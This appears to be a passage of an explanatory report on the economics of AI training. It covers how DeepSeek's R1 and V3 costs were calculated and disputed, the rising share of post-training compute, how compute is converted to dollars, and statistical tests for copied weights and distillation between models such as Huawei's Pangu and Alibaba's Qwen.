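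Press coverage did not always distinguish the $294,000 from the cost of the base model. CTV News compared the $294,000 with the much higher figures reported for American rivals, though those usually cover pre-training. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared it with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that a new model could one day cost $100 billion, and judged the forecast "completely shot down", before adding that the base model had cost around another $6 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made the better comparison, between the combined total and the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost.

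The $294,000 also omits experiments. Guo and colleagues mention preparatory work on A100 chips with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, but their cost table lists only H800-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes distilling reasoning ability from an R1-series model into V3 during post-training, but the 5,000 GPU-hours it reports for that phase are too few to include training a teacher like R1. The R1 paper does not state whether its own total covers the version that taught V3, so that version's training may be missing from both accounts.

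### A growing share

Post-training has since taken up more of the total. The table gives its size relative to pre-training.

| Model | Post-training relative to pre-training | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5% | GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | More than 10% | "Cost", not defined further |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 | More than 100% | "Compute", not defined further |

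*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of V3's pre-training compute, but that is a ratio of GPU-hours. Measured in operations, the ratio is only about 0.2–0.6%.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) is similarly ambiguous when it states that the post-training budget exceeded 10% of the pre-training cost. If this means 10% of V3's GPU-hours, post-training took at least 266,000, nearly twice R1's total. At R1-Zero's speed, those hours would have added only 0.5–1.6% to V3's operations. If it means operations, post-training added at least 10%. DeepSeek also continued V3.2's pre-training on another 944 billion tokens, which by the usual rule added 6% to V3's operation count. An analyst who used V3's original token count for V3.2 would therefore leave out this extra pre-training, which may have taken more operations than all the reinforcement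 learning.

For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search, each with large-scale reinforcement learning. It used their answers to train the final model, which then went through thousands more steps of reinforcement learning. An estimate based only on the settings of that last stage would leave out the compute used to train the specialists. Evaluating intermediate versions of a model also adds to the total. *Olmo 3* reports that evaluation took a larger share of compute in post-training, which lasted about nine days, than in pre-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

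The most extreme case is Composer 1.5, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor as stating that post-training the model took more compute than pre-training its base model. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold from Composer 1 while keeping the same base. An estimate that counted only pre-training would therefore miss more than half the total. The ratio can't be converted to FLOP without the size of the base model.

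The leading American developers have published no comparable ratio for their main models. Kourabi and Patel (2026) argue that these companies' major gains now come from scaling up reinforcement learning, and in the V3.2 paper DeepSeek attributes part of open models' lag to too little post-training compute. Both are reasons to expect reinforcement learning to take a larger share of training compute at the frontier, but neither source estimates that share. Epoch AI calls the public data on scaling reinforcement learning thin and thinks the technique has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models. The share may therefore have grown more slowly than the gains suggest.

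*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some experimental support for a rising share. The researchers pre-trained small models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, dividing fixed compute budgets between the two stages in different ways. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With too little pre-training, the model was too weak to benefit from the puzzles, but beyond a certain point adding puzzles helped more than adding games. These models are far smaller than GPT-6 Astra and were trained only on chess, so the result is better evidence that the share rises than it is for any particular percentage.

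More compute does not always produce a better model, either. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the most likely next token at only 1–4% of positions. Training the original model directly at the positions where it was most uncertain matched or exceeded the results of reinforcement learning on mathematics tests, with about a thousandth of the training compute. The experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the method may not work for long tasks that involve tools. Where it does work, an analyst who inferred post-training compute from higher scores could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

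An operation count based on pre-training alone is therefore best treated as a minimum. For R1, it omits less than 1% of the operations. For V4-Pro, post-training equal to 10% of pre-training would raise the estimate from 9.7×10^24 to 1.07×10^25 FLOP. A hardware estimate can be too high if it assumes the same utilization for all GPU-hours. Applying 40% utilization to R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours gives 1.4×10^23 FLOP, which is 7 to 23 times too high, so an analyst needs separate GPU-hour figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

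## Turning compute into money, and the dispute over DeepSeek-V3

To put a price on training compute, an analyst works out how many chip-hours the operations would take and multiplies by the price of a chip-hour:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu used this formula in March 2026 to estimate what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had spent on training. For pre-training and fine-tuning, they assumed a utilization of 15–35%, lower than the usual 30–50% because the H800 has less memory and network bandwidth than the H100. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

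Those two ranges produce very different cost estimates for V3, whose pre-training took 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using the H800's BF16 peak, 35% utilization and $1.50 an hour give 2.6 million GPU-hours and $4.0 million, while 15% utilization and $3.00 an hour give 6.2 million GPU-hours and $18.5 million. Denain and Wu treat each limit as a 10th or 90th percentile, so both extremes at once would be unlikely, but an analyst who knew the exact operation count could still be wrong about the cost by a factor of two or more. If a developer publishes its GPU-hours, the analyst only has to estimate the price. Over the same price range, V3's 2.788 million hours would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour is near the general trend Epoch AI gives for H100s.

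### Four amounts that people call the cost

The formula gives the cost of renting the chips for exactly the hours the final training run used. A rental price also has to cover the owner's buildings, power, idle time and profit.

A company that owns its chips can instead charge a run only for the value the chips lose while it lasts. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year, because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. For a run of a few months, their formula amounts to:

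hardware cost of a run = value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and the multiplier is 0.32 instead of 0.28 because a chip loses value fastest at the start of the year. The value per chip includes its share of the server and the network. Assuming V3's chips were worth $25,000 each when training began, the run used up about $2.6 million of their value. Adding energy, which averages 9% of the total in Cottier and colleagues' estimates, would bring V3's cost to about $2.8 million, half the rental cost. Across the models they studied, rental prices also gave costs about twice as high on average.

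The capital needed to buy the chips is far larger, because a company has to buy all of them even if it needs them for only two months. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the final run used up $40 million in hardware value and energy. V3's 2,048 chips would have cost $51 million at $25,000 each. Cottier and colleagues consider the purchase price the better guide to how hard it is for a new company to enter the field, and the written-off cost the better guide to the longer-term economics of training and running models.

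Yearly spending on R&D compute is a separate figure, which includes experiments and unreleased models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024.

None of the four includes staff costs. Cottier and colleagues added these costs for GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Computing hardware accounted for 47–64% of total development cost, research and engineering staff for 29–49%, and energy for 2–6%. Excluding company shares given to staff, the staff portion falls to 19–33%.

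The staff figures are rough. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in each paper and assumed that most of them spent between 5% and 80% of their working time on the model, at a total yearly pay of $210,000 to $690,000. Staff make up the largest share of the cost for Gemini Ultra, at 49%. Its paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Google also pays less for its own TPU chips than other companies pay for Nvidia's, which lowers the hardware share. The totals exclude the costs of data-centre buildings and of acquiring training data.

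Cottier and colleagues also had to guess how much compute went into experiments. They assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run, based on evidence about GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's overall computing infrastructure. Later evidence suggests that experiments take much more than that. If so, hardware's share of the total is higher than these percentages, and staff's share is lower.

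### The $5.576 million figure and the sell-off

DeepSeek published its cost figures for V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks them down by phase.

| Phase | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

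This figure is the estimated rent for the GPUs used in the final training run, and probably nobody paid it. DeepSeek assumed the price of $2 per GPU-hour, and according to Patel and colleagues of SemiAnalysis, the company mostly runs its own data centres.

DeepSeek states directly below the $5.576 million total that the figure covers only V3's official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. But a hurried reader could easily have missed this, because DeepSeek calls the figure "our total training costs" in the sentence just before, and the abstract gives the GPU-hours for V3's "full training" without mentioning the exclusion.

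The figure drew little attention outside the field for a month. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and by 27 January its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's share price fell about 17% that day. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) puts the loss in market value at $589 billion.

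Press reports linked the fall to cost. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a news-agency report from the following day, attributes the worldwide sell-off in technology shares to an AI assistant that DeepSeek said ran at "a fraction of the cost" of existing services. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says the $5.6 million figure and R1's low prices together sent technology shares plunging and led some people to argue that American export controls had backfired. It rejects that argument. V3's figure had already been public for a month, so it can't have caused the sell-off alone. R1's test scores and the app's sudden popularity must have made investors take the figure seriously.

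Investors who sold were betting that cheaper training would reduce chip sales. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had record revenue of $130.5 billion in its financial year and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called demand for the new Blackwell chips "extraordinary". Nvidia had earned nearly all of that revenue before the sell-off, so Huang's statement is more relevant, though he had an obvious interest in making it.

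### What the critics were counting

Bank of America was among the first to object. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that the bank called the figure "misleading" because it left out research and experiments. DeepSeek had already stated in its own report that the figure excluded them.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted the $6 million as the cost of training one model but objected to comparing it with the billions that American companies spend. He thought the right comparison was the few tens of millions of dollars that Anthropic had spent to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models of the previous year. By those guesses, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as they did, so he concluded that it was "on-trend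 at best".

That conclusion depends on Sonnet's exact cost, which Amodei declined to give. V3 was cheaper than the trend only if Sonnet cost more than $45 million, and "a few" tens of millions could be above or below that. The fourfold decline and the factor of two were also Amodei's own judgements. He heads a company that competes with DeepSeek, and he made them in an essay arguing for stricter export controls. His argument is still a good reason to doubt that V3 was a hundred times cheaper than its American counterparts, as some early comparisons implied.

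Two days after Amodei's essay, Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline figure wrong and compared it to quoting the price of one component as the price of a finished product. They pointed out that DeepSeek had taken months to develop multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving form of attention used in V3, which required both staff and GPU time. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate, and were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

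SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the rest were H20s, a version with far less computing power that Nvidia made for China after the United States tightened its export rules. heise's *DeepSeek* gives SemiAnalysis's full count as 60,000, made up of 30,000 H20s, the 20,000 other Hopper chips and 10,000 older A100s. On that count, the $1.6 billion is about $27,000 per chip, including servers.

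The $944 million almost certainly covers several years. A Hopper chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws at most about 1.7 kilowatts. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for 60,000 of them would cost about $90 million a year, so the rest must be other running costs, further years of operation, or both. The two SemiAnalysis figures add up to $2.5 billion, but that total isn't comparable to the $5.576 million, because it covers owning and running every chip for years, while the $5.576 million covers using 2,048 of them for two months.

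Epoch AI replied at the end of January that it had found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported V3's training. It also said that the cost figures left out experiments, staff and administration.

| Source | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | $5.576 million | Rent for the final training run, at an assumed price |
| Epoch AI | $5.3 million | Rent for pre-training only, at the same price |
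| Amodei | "A few $10M's" | Training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet; type of cost not specified |
| Amodei | About $1 billion | Purchase price of 50,000 Hopper chips |
| Patel and colleagues | More than $500 million | Hardware spending since the company began |
| Patel and colleagues | About $1.6 billion | Capital tied up in servers |
| Patel and colleagues | $944 million | Cost of operating the servers |

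All of these amounts could be true at once. None of the critics offered evidence against the 2.788 million GPU-hours.

### Where they really disagreed

The size of DeepSeek's chip stock was disputed. The figure of 50,000 predates the argument over V3. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, written when few people outside China had heard of the company, cites it as Patel's "best guess" and contrasts it with the 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek acknowledged. Those A100s are better documented. Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a Chinese interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reports that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, spent 1 billion yuan on a cluster of about 10,000. That is around $140 million, or 25 times the $5.576 million rent for V3's final run, so even without SemiAnalysis's estimate it was clear that DeepSeek's computing equipment was worth much more than that rent.

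Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis said they believed the total was 50,000 Hopper chips, including chips that High-Flyer used for trading and some H20s that were still on order. Some people who repeated the number wrongly described all the chips as H100s. According to heise, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and Amodei made the same mistake in interviews before correcting it in a footnote. SemiAnalysis estimated that only about a fifth of the Hopper chips were H100s.

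That fifth matters because the United States has never allowed H100s to be sold to China. Amodei reasoned that DeepSeek must have obtained any H100s by smuggling, but also noted Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek's work fully complied with export controls. The H800, the stated training hardware for V3, was legal to export until October 2023, so smuggling is not in question if DeepSeek bought its H800s before then.

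Amodei also claimed that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was "not vastly different" from that of American AI companies. He inferred this from what its chips had cost to buy, which was less careful than the rest of his essay. Renting 50,000 chips at $2 an hour for a year would cost $876 million, and most of these were H20s, which should be cheaper. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute alone in 2024. Even if SemiAnalysis was right about the chips, OpenAI was probably spending several times as much as DeepSeek.

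### Evidence since 2025

The most detailed later evidence comes from a recording, leaked in July, of a May 2026 investor meeting. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the recording is authentic. Beliūnas finds that one of the pricing claims in it matches a profit margin DeepSeek had published, and reports that Liang described a fleet of 20,000 GPUs.

Liang's number, from a year and a half later, is well below SemiAnalysis's 50,000. SemiAnalysis may have overestimated, or Liang may have left out High-Flyer's chips and older chip models. The type of chip also matters, because 20,000 Blackwells could do more arithmetic than 50,000 Hoppers that were mostly H20s. On the present evidence, Liang's number makes SemiAnalysis's estimate more doubtful but doesn't refute it.

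According to the minutes that ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* discusses, Liang told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and that larger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the minutes are genuine, the remark supports the suspicion that DeepSeek has got around export controls. But the remark concerns 2026, so it is not evidence that V3 was trained on anything other than H800s.

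The minutes also describe costs that no compute formula would capture. In the translation published by Momentum Works, Liang complains that high-quality data annotation, in which people write or grade examples for training, costs as much in China as in the United States. He says half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that, according to the minutes, AI salaries are a relatively small share of total spending. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 in early 2025. At the $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues use as typical yearly pay, salaries would still come to $50 million a year, nine times the rent for V3's final run. Chinese pay may well be lower on average, though Patel and colleagues had heard of offers above $1.3 million.

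DeepSeek has since raised far larger sums. Liang and the company's first outside investors put in about $7.4 billion in mid-2026, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports a second round of nearly $16 billion in October. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) describes computing power as the main purpose of that round and mentions earlier reports of a large data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia. In November, Stan (2026) quoted Liang in *China’s AI financing gap*: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." These sums don't show what DeepSeek spent in 2024, but they are hard to reconcile with the early idea that a company could stay near the frontier for a few million dollars.

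### How much R&D compute goes into final runs

DeepSeek has never published its R&D compute spending. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Denain and Wu used the filings to estimate how much of that spending went to final training runs.

They took total R&D compute spending from the filings and estimated the cost of the final runs with the formula at the start of this section. Since a company pays for a model's development before releasing it, they matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilization, price and any uncertain operation counts. In each repetition they used the same utilization and price for every model, because they reasoned that both depend mostly on market conditions. Errors in these two assumptions therefore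 don't average out across models.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The percentages are less precise than they look. OpenAI's comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024. If the research compute were not spread over several years, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%. If it were spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion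 and the share 8%.

Most of the uncertainty on the other side of the ratio comes from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The lowest values give a cost of $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion, so GPT-4.5 could account for 3% to 24% of the $5 billion.

The estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on a video model called Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million, or 4% to 36% of the company's R&D compute spending. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending that went to final training runs falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. They regard that as a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but couldn't remove the research behind them.

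Z.ai's share may be overstated, because its filing counts only the computing services it bought from other companies and leaves out hardware it owned or leased. The ranges are too wide to establish that the three companies differ. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's result fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't.

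Even so, final runs took less than half of the spending in all three cases, and probably less than a quarter. Anthropic's figures are roughly consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023, including the cost of serving customers. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet early in 2024. If "a few" tens of millions means $20–60 million, the run cost the equivalent of 5–14% of the 2023 spending.

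These results don't fit the assumption Cottier and colleagues made in 2024 that development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, which puts the final run's share between 25% and 83%. Part of the difference is in what each group counted. Cottier and colleagues wanted the compute behind a single model, while a company's R&D spending also pays for basic research and for models it never releases. Denain and Wu also measured spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money.

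The share also changes over time. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It also estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI trained in 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Applying the shares to V3

If DeepSeek had divided its spending as these companies did, V3's $5.576 million would imply the following R&D compute costs:

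- at MiniMax's 22.6%: $25 million
- at Z.ai's 12.3%: $45 million
- at OpenAI's 9.6%: $58 million

This is only an illustration. The shares cover about a year at three other companies, each with several models, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows its share. The calculation also assigns V3 research in proportion to the cost of its final run, although DeepSeek had developed some of V3's main ideas for V2 and later used V3 as the base for R1. The error ranges are wide, and using 6.4%, the low end of MiniMax's range without Hailuo, would give $87 million. The calculation covers only compute, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and excludes staff and data.

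The illustration is useful mainly for comparison with the estimates of DeepSeek's chip stock. At $2 an hour, $25–58 million would pay for 12 to 29 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 1,400 to 3,300 chips running for a year. DeepSeek could have done that much computing on the H800s and A100s it had acknowledged, so V3's development did not require a hidden stock of chips.

If DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips throughout 2024, they could have supplied 438 million GPU-hours, of which V3's final run would have used 0.6%. That is far below the share at any of the three companies. Most of the chips would have been idle or used for High-Flyer's trading, serving customers or training other models, unless they arrived late in the year or SemiAnalysis's count was too high.

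## Testing a released model for its origins and training methods

A company that claims to have trained its own model may have started from someone else's weights or trained on a rival's outputs. For open-weight models, outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's account. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts 2.9 million model repositories, that naming a parent model is optional, and that nobody verifies the entry. An earlier survey it cites found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models.

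An outsider who has the weights of two models can detect quite reliably whether one was copied from the other. Distillation is much harder to detect, because the student model learns from the teacher model's text and takes none of its parameters.

### What the files show

The weight files of an open model begin with a list of its parameter tables, giving the name, dimensions and number format of each. This list, the configuration file and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, together describe the model's design. The listed number format is the one the developer used to store the released model, and training may have used another.

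A similar design is poor evidence that two models share an origin, because developers openly reuse one another's designs. OpenLLaMA's weight matrices have the same dimensions as those of Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) found no significant relationship between the weights of DeepSeek-V3 and those of Kimi K2, which has a similar design. A shared tokenizer isn't proof of copied weights either, and a developer who copied the weights could replace the tokenizer.

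Analysts have to use a model's parameters or its answers to infer its training data, the order of its training phases and whether its training used another model's outputs.

### Tests for copied weights

Because parameters start out random, two developers who start separately get different numbers, and training on similar text does not make the tables match position by position. Fine-tuning a copied model, on the other hand, barely changes the direction of its parameters. The simplest test therefore compares the numbers at the same positions in both models, using cosine similarity:

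similarity = sum of (a × b) ÷ √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

Here a and b are the two models' parameters at each position. The result is 1 if the models are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir sample about half a million numbers for each type of table in each layer, so testing a model with 7 billion parameters requires reading 100–300 MB instead of downloading about 15 GB. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

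This test is easy to defeat. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called channels, and anyone can reorder the channels. If they rearrange every table of parameters to match, the model gives the same answers, but its parameters no longer line up with the original's. Bin Adil and Aamir also compare properties that reordering doesn't change, such as how widely the numbers in each layer are spread.

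Researchers tested a tool for identifying a model's parent on 15 models whose developers had documented their parentage. They compared each model with eight possible parents, which gave 13 true parent-child pairs and 107 false ones. The tool found all 13 and raised no false alarms. Because the sample is small, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.8% and the detection rate as low as 79% (each at 95% confidence). *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports that its tests identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models.

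A model's weights can sometimes also show how its developer made it. Zhang matched the 16 layers of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B to the first six layers of the larger Llama 3.1 8B, every third layer after that, and the last two, and so reconstructed which layers Meta had cut out. A merged model is roughly a weighted average of several others, and Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate the averaging weight each one received. In one test, their estimates were within 0.011 of the published values.

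Two models can match without one being copied from the other. Zhang trained four small models, using two sets of random starting values and two datasets. Models trained on the same text from different starting values did not match, so similar data does not trigger the test. But models with the same starting values matched even after training on different text, so two developers who used the same software and random seed could produce matching models independently.

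### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 4 July 2025, a little-known group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its 72-billion-parameter model, Pangu Pro MoE, from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had allegedly used upcycling, in which a developer turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and continues training it.

The group's evidence is in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025). They calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each of the four attention tables (query, key, value and output) in every layer. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread changed from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled each curve to the same mean and variance and calculated the correlation between the two models' curves.

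| Attention table | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. In a separate check of models with a known parent, including one that Alibaba itself had upcycled, the curves stayed close to the parent's.

The test's weakness is that it reduces billions of parameters to one number per layer for each table. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to establish how often unrelated models reach a correlation of 0.9. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued for days about the figure of 0.927 on its own, until someone showed it beside the range for unrelated models.

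Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports Huawei's claim that it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked all open-source components. Neither report mentions any measurements from Huawei. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it.

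zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This adds little to the case, because the accusation was about weights rather than code. Alibaba publishes its code for others to use, and developers who reuse it should keep the copyright notice.

In August, Zhang published a much stronger test. The two models have different tokenizers, but 101,486 tokens appear in both. Zhang took the list of numbers that each model stores for each of these tokens and calculated the rotation that best turned one model's lists into the other's. For unrelated models, the result should look like a random rotation. If one model came from the other, it should be close to a simple reordering of the channels. The score, c, measures how close it is, up to a maximum of n, the number of channels. The probability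 of a score at least this high for models with independent starting values is roughly:

p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for the test's search through every possible order of the channels. With 5,120 channels, a score of 278 or less would be no evidence. Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862, which gives a probability of about 10^−3,222,000. Zhang warns that rounding errors could halve the score in an extreme case, but the probability would still be around 10^−793,000.

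Such a number rules out coincidence, but not a mistake in the analysis or a shared random seed. A shared seed is hard to believe, though, because the two companies' models differ in vocabulary and design. Zhang found the same correspondence in the attention tables and the shared expert. The test can't show which model is the original, but Huawei released Pangu about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B.

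Zhang concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights, which is by far the most likely explanation. Huawei may still have done a great deal of training on Ascend chips, as it said, because a developer can continue training a copied model on any hardware. The evidence contradicts only Huawei's claim that it trained the model from scratch. Huawei could have answered that evidence by publishing versions of the weights saved early in training.

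### Comparing answers when the weights are closed

A company that copies an open model and sells access to it over the internet doesn't publish weights that could be compared with the original's. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed a test that needs only the models' outputs. They send the same random prompts to the suspected copy and its possible parent and record the first token each model produces. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way. They measure similarity as the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.

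A raw similarity of 50% doesn't by itself show that one model came from another, because unrelated models also agree on many tokens. The researchers therefore measure how often the suspect agrees with control models, which are similar to the possible parent but known not to be the suspect's ancestors. They conclude that the suspect came from the possible parent only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with every control. For example, if the suspect agreed with the possible parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45%, the difference would be significant, at almost four standard errors.

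On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the test found 80–90% of the derived models using 3,000 prompts, and 90–95% of the parents it named were correct. Using more prompts reveals weaker similarities, including those between models that are alike but not derived from one another, so the test finds more true parents but also names more false ones.

The controls matter even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct accusations fell to 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in the other collection, which included specialized models for subjects such as medicine and coding. Two medical models will agree with each other more than either agrees with a general one, so the controls for a suspected medical model need to be medical models too.

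These accuracy figures also depend on how common copying is. In the larger collection, 383 of the 531 models were derived from others. If only 50 of 1,000 models were derived, a test that finds 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag about 43 models correctly and 48 wrongly. Positive results are more reliable when there is already a specific suspicion, as with Pangu and Qwen. In that setting, Nikolić and colleagues found that almost 100% of positive results were correct.

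Their largest test models had 4 billion parameters, and they did not consider developers who deliberately disguise a model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses cases where several relatives resemble the suspect model about equally. Its method returns a set of models that should contain all the true relatives at a chosen confidence level, so the analyst doesn't have to name a single parent.

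### Signs of distillation

DeepSeek made several small models by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, so these are known cases of distillation. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared how these distilled models and 33 candidate models represent tokens internally. For the distilled Llama model, the two closest matches were Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and the third was a Qwen model also distilled from R1. Tests for copied weights would likewise identify Meta or Alibaba as the source and miss DeepSeek's role. Bin Adil and Aamir say their tool does not detect distillation.

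The best-known sign of distillation is a model that gives another model's name as its own. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this systematically in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. A program repeatedly rewrote 50 initial prompts to get past each model's training about its own identity, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the answers contradicted the facts. In the strict version, an answer counted only if the model claimed to be a different known model or to come from another company.

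DeepSeek-V3 did this in 25% of attempts and R1 in 29%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, almost never did. When the researchers excluded prompts that mentioned a model or company, V3's rate fell to 7% and R1's to 5%, so many of the wrong names came from the prompts.

Lee and colleagues checked samples of the strict judgements by hand for four models and agreed with 96–100% of the positive ones. This shows that the judge could recognize a false identity, but not that a false identity means distillation. They had no models with confirmed teachers on which to test that link, so they could not estimate a false-alarm rate.

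Lee and colleagues' own results give a reason to doubt that false identity claims measure distillation. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, before post-training, claimed a false identity in 20.8% of attempts, and the post-trained version did so in 0.1%. They interpret this as more distillation in base models, but a simpler explanation is that post-training teaches a model its name. A company could distil heavily from Claude and then quickly train the student model to give its own name, and this measure would miss the distillation.

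A model can often be identified by its writing style. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier on different models' answers to the same prompts, and it learned to identify which model wrote each answer with very high accuracy. Shuffling the words in each answer made little difference, which means that much of a model's style is in its choice of words. But such a classifier can only pick the most likely source from the models it was trained to recognize, and telling models apart does not show whether one was trained on another's output.

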